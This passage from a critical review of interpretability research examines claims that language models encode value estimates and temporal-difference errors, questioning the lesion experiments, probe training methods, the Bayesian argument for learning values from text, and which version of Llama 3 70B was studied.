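None of these scores shows that the model estimates its *own* chance of success. A probe that detects difficult questions would also predict success, because most models fail difficult questions. Researchers could test for this by giving the same questions to two models that fail on different ones. A probe trained on one model should predict both models' results about equally well if it detects only difficulty, but should predict its own model's results better if it detects that model's chance of success, especially on questions that only one of the two can answer.

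### Switching off the value neurons

Xu and colleagues next tested Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo on MATH500 problems after setting the value neurons to zero in one layer at a time. This model is a version of Qwen-2.5-7B with additional reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. With its value neurons intact, it solved 75.2 per cent of the problems. The table gives its accuracy, in per cent, with the value neurons in each layer set to zero.

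| Coordinates set to zero (1 per cent) | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value neurons | 37.0 | 13.6 | 29.4 | 1.2 | 20.3 |
| Random | 77.0 | 73.4 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 74.6 |
| Largest weights in the MLP's output | 74.6 | 61.6 | 75.4 | 75.0 | 71.6 |
| Chosen by Wanda, a pruning method | 74.8 | 48.2 | 67.0 | 73.4 | 65.8 |
| Chosen by a next-token probe | 76.4 | 76.8 | 77.4 | 75.2 | 76.4 |

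The value neurons clearly affect the model's performance. Factual recall hardly changed after they were lesioned, which suggests that the model did not break down completely. When the lesion was in layer 2, the model also kept much of its ability on easier tasks, though its accuracy fell from 93.0 to 52.8 per cent on GSM8K and from 82.2 to 66.2 per cent on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

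At layer 5, by contrast, the lesioned model's accuracy was 1.2 per cent, which means that it solved 6 of the 500 problems. A model that lost only its estimate of its chance of success should still solve easy problems, such as adding fractions, though it might leave mistakes uncorrected or abandon a good approach. An almost complete loss of ability is more likely to mean that the lesion damaged something more basic.

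The small effect on factual recall does not rule this out, because factual answers are usually much shorter than mathematical solutions. If a lesion caused an unrecoverable error at one token in 100, a three-token answer would still be correct 97 per cent of the time, but a 200-token solution only 13 per cent. A fair comparison would use long tasks that don't depend on judging progress, such as copying out a long passage or applying a fixed rule many times.

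Setting a coordinate to zero can also do damage unrelated to the information it carries. In a LessWrong post, Caples and Neuhaus report that residual stream coordinates vary widely in scale. Suppose a coordinate stays near 50 and varies by only 1 with the chance of success. Setting it to zero shifts it by about 50, whereas replacing it with its average removes the same information with a shift of about 1.

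The removal also distorts the other coordinates, because Qwen divides the whole vector by its overall size before each attention or MLP step. If the other 3,583 coordinates have a typical size of 1, removing the one with a value of 50 makes them about 30 per cent larger after this division.

Xu and colleagues tested this explanation in layer 2. Zeroing the model's *massive activations*, a few exceptionally large values, left its MATH500 accuracy at 76.0 per cent. Zeroing *rogue dimensions*, coordinates that dominate comparisons between vectors, lowered it to 65.8 per cent. Zeroing value neurons lowered it much further, to 37.0 per cent. These results make large activations a less likely explanation in layer 2, but the controls do not cover layer 5, where the lesion did the most damage.

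The researchers describe their intervention experiments as preliminary. They note that large activations may confound the results and that the probe might select different coordinates if the model answered the problems again. They also thank Nell Watson for an independent, preregistered replication, which they say improved their understanding of the results.

Xu and colleagues trained the next-token probe in the same way as the value probe, but it selected almost entirely different coordinates. The overlap with the value neurons (shared coordinates divided by all coordinates in either set) was 0.7 per cent, close to the 0.5 per cent expected by chance. They take this as evidence that value neurons are specific to reward. However, zeroing the coordinates that best predict the next token did no harm, even though the model writes its solutions by predicting one token after another. The selection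 method evidently does not always find coordinates that the model needs for the probe's target. The damage from zeroing value neurons may therefore have a cause other than the loss of value information.

*Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, 2026) uses a stricter test to study grammar. It compares the lesion of interest with a control that makes the model equally bad at predicting text overall. The control did more damage on tasks unrelated to grammar, while the main lesion specifically impaired grammar. Researchers could test value neurons the same way by finding other coordinates whose removal harms text prediction equally, then comparing how each removal affects solving problems, recalling facts and judging whether an answer is correct.

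### How training shapes the probe

The TD errors in this experiment come from training the probe, so the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the language model itself uses TD learning. The same loss would produce value estimates from any input related to the model's success, even the length of the question.

The loss may distort the estimates. As written in the paper, it depends on both predictions in each TD error. If training adjusts both, the method is residual gradient rather than ordinary TD, and it discourages sudden changes in the estimates.

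Suppose the model answers a question correctly half the time, and after one paragraph its chance is either 0.9 or 0.1. If the paragraph and the final mark are the only two steps, estimates of 0.7 and 0.3 minimize the loss, halfway between the starting value and the correct ones. With more tokens, the estimate would move gradually towards the outcome after the decisive step instead of jumping. Ordinary TD would avoid this distortion. The distortion would not invalidate the tests at the end of the question, because the estimate at the start would still be 0.5.

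The choice of loss also affects which coordinates the researchers call value neurons. In the February version, they trained a second probe on the final result alone and zeroed the top 1 per cent of its coordinates.

| Probe used to choose the coordinates | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with TD errors | 37.0 | 13.6 | 29.4 | 1.2 | 20.3 |
| Trained on the final result only | 74.8 | 69.0 | 53.6 | 68.2 | 66.4 |

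Xu and colleagues conclude that TD training finds the coordinates that matter more for reasoning. But both probes predict whether the answer will be correct. If a small fixed group of coordinates held this information, both methods should find most of that group, and the lesions should have similar effects.

The difference may arise because the TD loss penalises changes in prediction between neighbouring tokens. This could favour coordinates that stay steady throughout a response, including large constant ones that later layers rely on. Ranking coordinates by weight alone adds to the uncertainty, because a large weight does not necessarily mean a large contribution. A coordinate that varies a hundred times less than another needs a hundred times the weight to have the same influence on the probe.

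Researchers could test this with a simple control, in which they shuffle the marks so that "right" and "wrong" no longer match the answers, then train the same probe with the same TD loss. This probe could learn nothing general about success. If zeroing its top 1 per cent of coordinates also ruined the model, the damage would come from how the method selects coordinates, not from the loss of a value signal.

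### Looking for changes in the chance of success

A TD error differs from a value because it is brief, like the burst of a dopamine cell. In a mathematical solution, the TD error should jump at the decisive step and then return to baseline, while the estimated chance of success stays high.

Xu and colleagues call coordinates that behave this way *dopamine neurons*. Their method for finding these neurons changed considerably between the two versions of the paper.

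In February, they selected problems that the model solved although the value probe had given it a low chance of success, and problems that it failed although the probe had given it a high chance. For each coordinate, they measured the highest sustained activity in the unexpected successes and the lowest sustained activity in the unexpected failures. The coordinate's *dopamine score* was the difference between the medians of these two measurements, and they classified the 50 highest-scoring coordinates in each layer as dopamine neurons.

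This score can be high for a coordinate that has nothing to do with TD errors. The researchers standardised the activity, so nearly every coordinate rises above zero at some point in a response and falls below it at another. A coordinate with large, slow swings in every response would get a high score, because the method never compares the coordinate's peaks in successful responses with its peaks in failed ones.

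The February version mainly supports the claim with examples. Coordinate 1,517 in layer 5 rose around the 300th token of one solution, when the model reached a key conclusion, then fell back and rose again near the final answer. In another solution, it dropped as the model made a mistake. These patterns look more like TD errors than values, but the researchers selected the coordinate for its large peaks and troughs. It also scored highly on a second set of problems, so its swings are at least not limited to one set. Xu and colleagues recommend in that version that future work use quantitative measures.

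In the current version, the researchers split each response into paragraphs, estimate the chance of success at each boundary from repeated completions, and use the change across a paragraph as its TD error. They then average each coordinate's standardised activity over the paragraph and train a probe to predict the TD error from these averages.

The probe is trained and tested only on paragraphs that change the chance of success by more than 0.3 in either direction. A threshold makes sense because the estimates are noisy. With ten completions at each boundary, for example, the difference between two estimates near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.22. Xu and colleagues compared four thresholds, averaging over all layers of Qwen-2.5-7B-SimpleRL-Zoo. The rank correlation between the probe's predictions and the estimated TD errors was highest, at 0.281, with the threshold of 0.3. It was 0.152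 with a threshold of 0.1, 0.267 with 0.2, and 0.193 with 0.4.

Even the best of these correlations is weak, although individual layers may do better. Suppose helpful and harmful paragraphs are equally common, and the probe can partly tell them apart but can't judge how much each one helps or harms. A correlation of 0.281 would then mean that it ranks a random helpful paragraph above a random harmful one about 69 per cent of the time.

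The threshold also makes it difficult to distinguish a TD error from the current chance of success. If the chance is above 0.7 after a paragraph, it cannot have fallen by more than 0.3, since it cannot have started above 1, so all such paragraphs that pass the threshold must be helpful. Likewise, those that end below 0.3 must be harmful. If all combinations of old and new chances were equally common, the average chance after a paragraph would be 0.77 for the helpful ones and 0.23 for the harmful ones.

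A coordinate that tracked only the current chance of success would thus look like a dopamine neuron. Paragraphs where the chance stays at 0.9 or 0.1 could distinguish the two, because the TD error there is zero while the value is extreme, but the threshold removes these paragraphs. A better test would compare paragraphs that end with the same chance but start with different ones. A true TD signal should be higher when the chance rose from 0.2 to 0.6 than when it fell from 1 to 0.6.

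The probe's input also contains some information that the model did not have when it wrote the paragraph, because the researchers standardise each coordinate using its mean and spread over the whole response, including later text. Using only the text up to the end of the paragraph would avoid this.

A lesion experiment connects the two kinds of neurons. In Qwen-2.5-14B-SimpleRL-Zoo, zeroing the top 20 per cent of value neurons in earlier layers shifted the peaks and troughs of coordinate 1,517, while zeroing a random 20 per cent had little effect. Xu and colleagues see this as evidence of a connected reward system. But zeroing 1 per cent severely impaired the smaller model. A lesion twenty times as large could disturb nearly any later signal, so their interpretation would need evidence that unrelated coordinates keep their normal pattern.

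### Using the signals to guide an answer

Such signals can be useful even if the model itself does not use them. A *process reward model* scores the steps of a solution instead of only its final answer, and a search program can use these scores to decide which partial solutions to continue. Xu and colleagues used the dopamine probe to guide search in this way and reached an average accuracy of 72.3 per cent, compared with 67.3 per cent for the best alternative.

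The probe also worked on problems unlike those it was trained on. After training on MATH500, it raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K to 94.4 per cent. Always choosing the most likely next token gave 90.7 per cent, as did choosing steps at random, and another process reward model gave 92.8 per cent.

These results give stronger evidence than the correlations do that the activations contain information about the quality of a step, but that information need not be a TD error. When a program compares several possible next steps from the same partial solution, all of them start with the same chance of success, so the step with the highest TD error also leads to the highest chance of success. A probe for either quantity would therefore choose the same step.

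The search also adds a selection process that the model lacks when it writes a single answer. The improvement shows that an outside program can use the information, but the model might not use it to choose its own next step.

### Models before reinforcement learning

Many of the models in the study were trained on more than text prediction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct were also trained to follow instructions, and the SimpleRL-Zoo models were trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers. Such reinforcement learning might create or strengthen a signal for the chance of success, so results from these models cannot show what text prediction alone produces.

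Xu and colleagues addressed this by comparing Qwen-2.5-7B before reinforcement learning with SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero, two models that other developers had made from it. They trained a value probe for each model and compared the top 1 per cent of coordinates in layers 2 to 4. The table gives the overlap, measured as for the next-token probe. The last column converts this to the approximate share of each set that the two models have in common.

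| Models compared | Overlap | Share in common |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and SimpleRL-Zoo | 0.283 | 44% |
| Base model and PPO-Zero | 0.290 | 45% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero | 0.236 | 38% |
| Expected by chance | 0.005 | 1% |

The overlap is far too large to be a coincidence. Xu and colleagues conclude that the base model already represents value before reinforcement learning. They also use the mathematics of optimal policies to argue that a strong language model may contain value information, but they offer this argument as motivation, not proof.

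The overlap has a simpler explanation, however. All three models share the same pretraining, so they probably have the same unusually large or steady coordinates. If the probe tends to select such coordinates, it would pick many of the same ones in each model whether or not they carry value. This could also explain the overlap between value neurons from different sets of problems, which is also well above chance. Probes trained on shuffled marks would show how much overlap to expect without any value information.

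The paper reports where the base model's value neurons are, but not how well they predict success or what happens when they are set to zero. Both results would be more direct evidence. The most useful measurement would be the base model's AUC before it answers, compared with the AUC from question length and with the same model's AUC after reinforcement learning. Similar AUCs before and after reinforcement learning would suggest that the information comes mostly from pretraining.

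In such a test, a probe could also predict success by detecting whether the model is about to answer at all, because a base model sometimes continues a question with more questions or never states a final result in the expected form. Researchers could reduce this problem by putting a few solved examples in the prompt and scoring only complete answers.

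## Whether learning to predict text amounts to learning values

If a base model already represents values, next-token prediction must have produced them, although its training loss contains no rewards. An argument for expecting this has four premises:

1. **Text records goals and results.** Much of it describes people trying to achieve something and what came of it.
2. **Good prediction requires inference about people.** A model predicts such text better if it works out what the people in it will do.
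3. **Values are a compact way to do this.** One number per option can sum up everything that may follow from choosing it.
4. **TD learning supplies the values.** The model calculates them by correcting each estimate with the next one.

The conclusion needs all four, and the later premises have less support than the earlier ones.

### Goals and results in the training text

Stories, bug reports, travel diaries and chess games all describe someone pursuing a goal, and many of them include the outcome. Meta (2024) reported pretraining Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens from publicly available sources, with four times as much code as for Llama 2. A dataset this large almost certainly contains many records of people trying something, failing and trying again.

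Few of these records resemble the input of a TD learner, which needs states, actions and rewards in the order they occurred. A news report often gives the result in its first sentence. The standard file format for chess games lists the result above the moves, so a model processing such a file already has the result when it predicts the moves. Writers also state values outright, as when a commentator calls a move a mistake or a reviewer gives a film two stars. A model can learn to repeat these judgements without estimating future outcomes.

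Distant consequences are another problem. Meta trained Llama 3 on sequences of 8,192 tokens, so no training sequence contained both an action and its consequence if they were further apart than that.

### How prediction leads to Bayesian inference

Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, explain why a network that learns to predict sequences from many tasks should come to approximate Bayesian inference over those tasks. Suppose each training sequence comes from a hidden task k, which occurs with probability p(k). The network reads the history h and assigns a probability q(x) to each possible next token x. Its average loss is

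−Σ p(x|h) log q(x) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

The entropy H(p) is the part of the loss that no predictor can remove. The second term measures how far q is from the true probabilities p. It is never negative, and it is zero only if the two are identical. The best possible prediction is therefore p itself, which is an average over the tasks:

p(x|h) = Σ p(k|h) p(x|h,k)

Each weight p(k|h) is the posterior probability of task k given the history h. The network is never given k, but it can reach the lowest loss only by making the same predictions as a program that infers k.

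For example, suppose that in a set of fruit-game records, half the players want apples and go left 90 per cent of the time, while the other half want oranges and go left 20 per cent of the time. The ideal predictions for a new player are as follows.

| Choices so far | Probability that the player wants apples | Probability of going left next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Left | 0.82 | 0.77 |
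| Left, left | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| Left, right | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Mikulik and colleagues (2020) tested the theory in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained recurrent networks on prediction tasks and bandits simple enough to have a known Bayesian solution. The networks behaved almost exactly like that solution, and their internal states corresponded to it closely enough that each system could approximately simulate the other.

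Meta similarly pretrained Llama with a mask that stops attention between documents. Each document therefore acts as a separate sequence, and any clues about its author or characters have to come from the document itself.

The theorem determines the best probabilities but not how a network calculates them. In the example, the log-odds that the player wants apples are 1.50 times the number of lefts minus 2.08 times the number of rights. A network could therefore make the best possible predictions by counting two words, without representing what anyone wants. The theorem also describes the lowest possible loss on the training text, which a real network may not reach. It guarantees nothing about a game unlike anything in that text.

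The training signal for inferring goals may also be weak. In the example, identifying the kind of player would lower a model's average loss per choice by 0.275, from 0.688 to 0.413 (in natural logarithms). If one token in a thousand recorded such a choice, the average loss per token would fall by less than 0.0003. But 15 trillion tokens would then contain 15 billion of these choices, so a model could still learn from them.

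### Values as a compact summary

Values are most useful to a predictor when the same preferences apply in many situations. Suppose a character chooses among ten dishes, and a softmax over ten fixed values describes the choices. Those ten numbers predict the choice from each of the 1,013 possible menus of two or more dishes. They also help when something changes. If the story mentions that the fish has spoiled, a model that represents the dishes' values can lower the fish's value, while a model that only counts past orders would keep predicting fish.

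This is a good reason to expect some representation of preferences, but real choices often don't follow fixed values. Hayes and colleagues found that language models tend to favour an option that did better than the one it was originally paired with, even when another option gives a larger reward.

Something simpler than value can also be enough for prediction. Fang and Rajan trained a network to imitate the best action on a grid, and it learned where the goal was and moved towards it. For predicting a traveller's next step, a direction is simpler to compute than a table of values, and the text often names the destination.

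### Why a policy does not determine values

A tempting shortcut avoids these objections by claiming that any good policy already contains a value function. Xu and colleagues use a version of this idea to motivate their search for value neurons. They start from *maximum-entropy reinforcement learning*, in which a policy earns a bonus for staying random. The best policy is then a softmax over action values, with a temperature τ:

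π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ)

Taking logarithms gives

log π(a|s) = (Q(s,a) − V(s))/τ

where V(s) = τ log Σ exp(Q(s,b)/τ). This "soft" value includes the bonus for randomness, so it is slightly higher than the ordinary value.

The formula seems to say that a language model's token probabilities contain values. But subtracting it for two actions in the same state removes V:

τ (log π(a|s) − log π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b)

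The policy determines only the differences between action values in a state, and only if the temperature τ is known. Adding any function f(s) to every action value in a state multiplies the softmax's numerator and denominator by exp(f(s)/τ), so the policy stays the same while the state value V changes by f(s).

Two mathematics problems illustrate this. In each, the model's last choice is between steps A and B, Q is the chance that the answer will be correct, and the temperature is 0.1.

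| | Hard problem | Easy problem |
|---|---|---|
| Q for step A | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Q for step B | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability of choosing A | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Soft value V | 0.23 | 0.93 |
| Chance of success | 0.17 | 0.87 |

The model behaves identically in both cases, but its chance of success is five times higher on the easy problem. The probabilities of A and B are not enough to calculate that chance.

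Knowing the rewards would remove the ambiguity. When a model writes an answer, each token leads to exactly one next state, and the only reward r comes at the end. Without discounting, Q(s,a) equals V(s′) for every token except the last, so the formula becomes τ log π(a|s) = V(s′) − V(s), which has the form of a TD error. Adding this up over the whole answer gives

τ log π(answer|question) = r − V(question)

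If τ and r are known, V follows. But the same equation implies that all correct answers to a question are equally probable, because they all have r = 1. Real language models are far from this. If a model gives each token a probability of about 0.8, a correct answer of 100 tokens has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and one of 200 tokens about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. A language model is therefore not the ideal policy for correctness that the formula describes.

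The formula can still fit any policy if the reward can vary. Setting Q equal to τ log π makes V zero everywhere, and this works equally well for a model that fails every problem. Xu and colleagues' probes are better evidence because they read activations instead of output probabilities, and a network's activations can contain information that its choices don't reveal.

A model is more likely to learn values from text that reports outcomes. To predict the number after "You get" in the fruit game, it has to estimate how many points to expect, not just which choice is better or by how much. But this requires estimating only the immediate reward. The grid prompt also gives a total, in sentences such as "You finished with -3 points", but the model can calculate it by adding up the individual points already in the text.

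A model needs a long-run forecast mainly when the text contains one, such as a chess annotation that White is winning. It might also compute one earlier, because later tokens can attend to earlier positions and training adjusts the earlier activations to help with later predictions. But the training loss does not require those activations to encode a value.

### From values to temporal-difference learning

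Even a model that represents values could have calculated them by planning. Wang and colleagues proved that a transformer can run TD updates, but small networks have learned to do so only when researchers trained them on values.

The Bayesian result is the best argument for expecting TD in a text predictor. If a document records the moves of a Q-learning agent, the ideal prediction depends on that agent's current Q-values, and the obvious way to track them is to repeat its updates. People may partly resemble such agents, since dopamine signals often resemble TD errors, so text about someone learning by trial and error might carry traces of TD learning. But writers usually report their conclusions and seldom record every attempt and its result.

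The hidden-graph task is a problem for the argument because Llama could reach the best possible accuracy by copying earlier neighbours, so the need for good predictions cannot by itself explain the map in its activations. The map could be a by-product of attention. If Demircan and colleagues are right that TD learning gives a model a more general representation of its task, the map could instead result from a general method that improves predictions in other documents.

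### Four meanings of learning values

Even if all four premises held, "the model has learned values" could still mean several different things.

| Meaning | Example | Most relevant finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inferring another agent's values | The model works out that a character prefers the coast road | Latents match the Q-values of the agent that Llama observes on the grid |
| Estimating values in a game | The model estimates that going left is worth 8.91 points | Llama's choices and latents in the fruit game |
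| Forecasting its own success | The model has a 70 per cent chance of solving a problem | Value neurons |
| Pursuing reward | The model chooses an action because it leads to reward, whatever the text makes likely | None |

The table omits the hidden-graph task because the task involves no rewards, and a model can predict future visits without preferring any of them.

Another agent's values and the values in a game are hard to separate in the published experiments. On the grid, the agent's estimates approach the true values as it learns, so a latent that matches one will eventually match the other. Demircan and colleagues' prompt with random rewards could help separate them, because the agent's moves still come from the true rewards. Latents that represent the agent's values should still match its Q-values, which the model could infer from the moves, whereas latents that represent the points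 in the prompt should match the values of a learner trained on the random rewards.

The fruit game has the same ambiguity. Its prompt describes the player as an optimal reinforcement learning agent, so Llama may be predicting what such a character would do. A researcher could change one sentence of the prompt so that the player wants as few points as possible. Llama should then choose the route that earns the fewest points. A latent for expected points would still be highest for the route that earns the most, whereas a latent for what the character wants would be highest for the route that earns the fewest.

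**A model's forecast of its own success** concerns its ability, not the worth of anything in the text. Meta's announcement reports that Llama sometimes produced the right reasoning for questions it struggled to answer. Meta's explanation is that the model could produce the right answer but not select it. Training on people's preferences between answers taught it to select. If that explanation is correct, any forecast of success in the earlier model had little influence on what it wrote. Meta gives no experiment to support the explanation.

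To pursue reward, the model would have to use its value estimates to steer towards a goal of its own. The reward tasks can't show this, because their prompts supply the goal. Llama was told to collect points and mostly did, but a model that was good at predicting the moves of a points-collecting player would do the same. On the grid and the hidden graph, Llama only predicted a record that already existed, and its predictions had no effect on what came next. Lesions can show that a signal influences Llama's moves, but the signal could do so while Llama is only playing the role the prompt describes. Value neurons aren't sufficient evidence either, since a model could predict success without steering towards it.

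Pretraining also gives a model no practice in influencing outcomes. The text is fixed, so a model's predictions never change the tokens that follow, and it can't lower its loss by steering toward text that is easier to predict. In reinforcement learning, the model's output determines the reward, so a tendency to pursue reward is more plausible in models trained this way. Xu and colleagues studied several such models but did not test for this tendency.

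A direct test would use prompts that mention points without giving anyone a reason to want them, or that describe a character with a different aim. If the model still chose the high-scoring option, and switched to another option when researchers raised its value signal for that option, this would be evidence of a preference that did not come from the prompt.

### What training Llama 3 70B received

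Demircan and colleagues write that their model "was not trained using an RL objective but simply to perform next-token prediction". Whether this is true depends on which version of Llama 3 70B they used. Meta released two in April 2024, a pretrained model and an instruction-tuned one that had gone through four further kinds of training:

- **Supervised fine-tuning** trains the model on examples of good responses.
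- **Rejection sampling** generates several responses and keeps the best for further training.
- **Proximal policy optimization (PPO)** is a reinforcement learning algorithm. It usually trains a separate network to estimate values, using errors closely related to TD errors.
- **Direct preference optimization (DPO)** makes the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the other. Because it compares responses to the same prompt, it uses only differences in reward, which leave V undetermined.

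*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which Demircan and colleagues cite for their model, gives a different account. It reports that Meta chose supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling and DPO over more complex reinforcement learning algorithms, which tend to be less stable and harder to scale. The two accounts probably describe different releases, since the paper came out with the later Llama 3.1 models in July 2024.

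| Version | Training after text prediction | Is "no RL objective" accurate? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, April 2024 | None | Yes |
| Instruction-tuned, April 2024 | Supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, PPO, DPO | No |
| Instruction-tuned, as in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Supervised fine-tuning, rejection sampling, DPO | Only in a narrow sense, because judgements of quality still shaped the model |

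Demircan and colleagues call their model only "Llama 3 70B" and don't say whether it was instruction-tuned. The pretrained version is more likely. They describe the model as pretrained on internet text, and they also name Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B without the suffix that developers normally add for tuned versions. Their sample prompts are ordinary text, with no markers separating a user's message from a reply, and Llama chooses a move by continuing the sentence "You pick". This evidence isn't conclusive, because a tuned model can continue the same sentence, and two of the three prompts open with a question. The exact name of the model file would settle the matter.

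Which version of the model the researchers used matters most for the claim that text prediction by itself teaches values. If they used the tuned version from April, PPO could have created or strengthened the TD latents. Running the same experiments on both versions would measure how much the tuning contributes.

Even the pretrained version had indirect contact with reinforcement learning. Its training text must have included textbooks, papers and programs that explain Q-learning, and the fruit-game prompt asks for a reinforcement learning agent by name. That phrase might prompt Llama to imitate the algorithm, which would be easy to check by removing it from the prompt. By 2023, the web also contained many answers from chatbots trained with reinforcement learning, and some of these were probably in Llama's training text. Such a model was "never trained with reinforcement learning" in the sense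 that no reward ever changed its weights, but that doesn't mean it had to discover value learning from stories and conversations alone.

### How readers have interpreted the findings

Demircan and colleagues' claims became more specific between versions. In the October 2024 preprint, they wrote that an algorithm suited to one kind of problem can emerge in a language model that was never explicitly trained to solve it. In the published paper, they wrote that in-context reinforcement learning can emerge "simply as a consequence of language pre-training". This claim about the cause depends on the model's training history. The additions to the published version included two more language models and the comparison with copying the best episode, but no comparison between models with different training.

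Both versions also describe a convergence between the learning mechanisms of language models and those of animals. The comparison is reasonable for correlational evidence, but neuroscientists have also produced learning in animals by stimulating dopamine neurons, and no one has yet shown the equivalent in Llama.

One online commentator took the preprint as mechanistic evidence that language models carry out internal search and optimisation in context. These are separate claims. TD learning can fairly be called optimisation in a broad sense, because repeated updates bring a set of estimates closer to a target. If Llama's latents carry out such updates, then some optimisation takes place within the prompt. The updates make the estimates more accurate, but they don't give the model an aim beyond the task in the prompt.

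*Search* means generating possible courses of action and comparing where they lead. TD learning stores a value for each option, so a learner can choose well without looking ahead. Strong evidence that Llama used TD learning in the fruit game would therefore count against search in that game. If Llama were searching, its activations before the first choice should represent both fruits and the choices available at each, and disrupting the representation of one fruit should change Llama's estimate only for the route that leads there. Demircan and colleagues looked for values and errors but not for routes under consideration, so their results leave open whether Llama searched.
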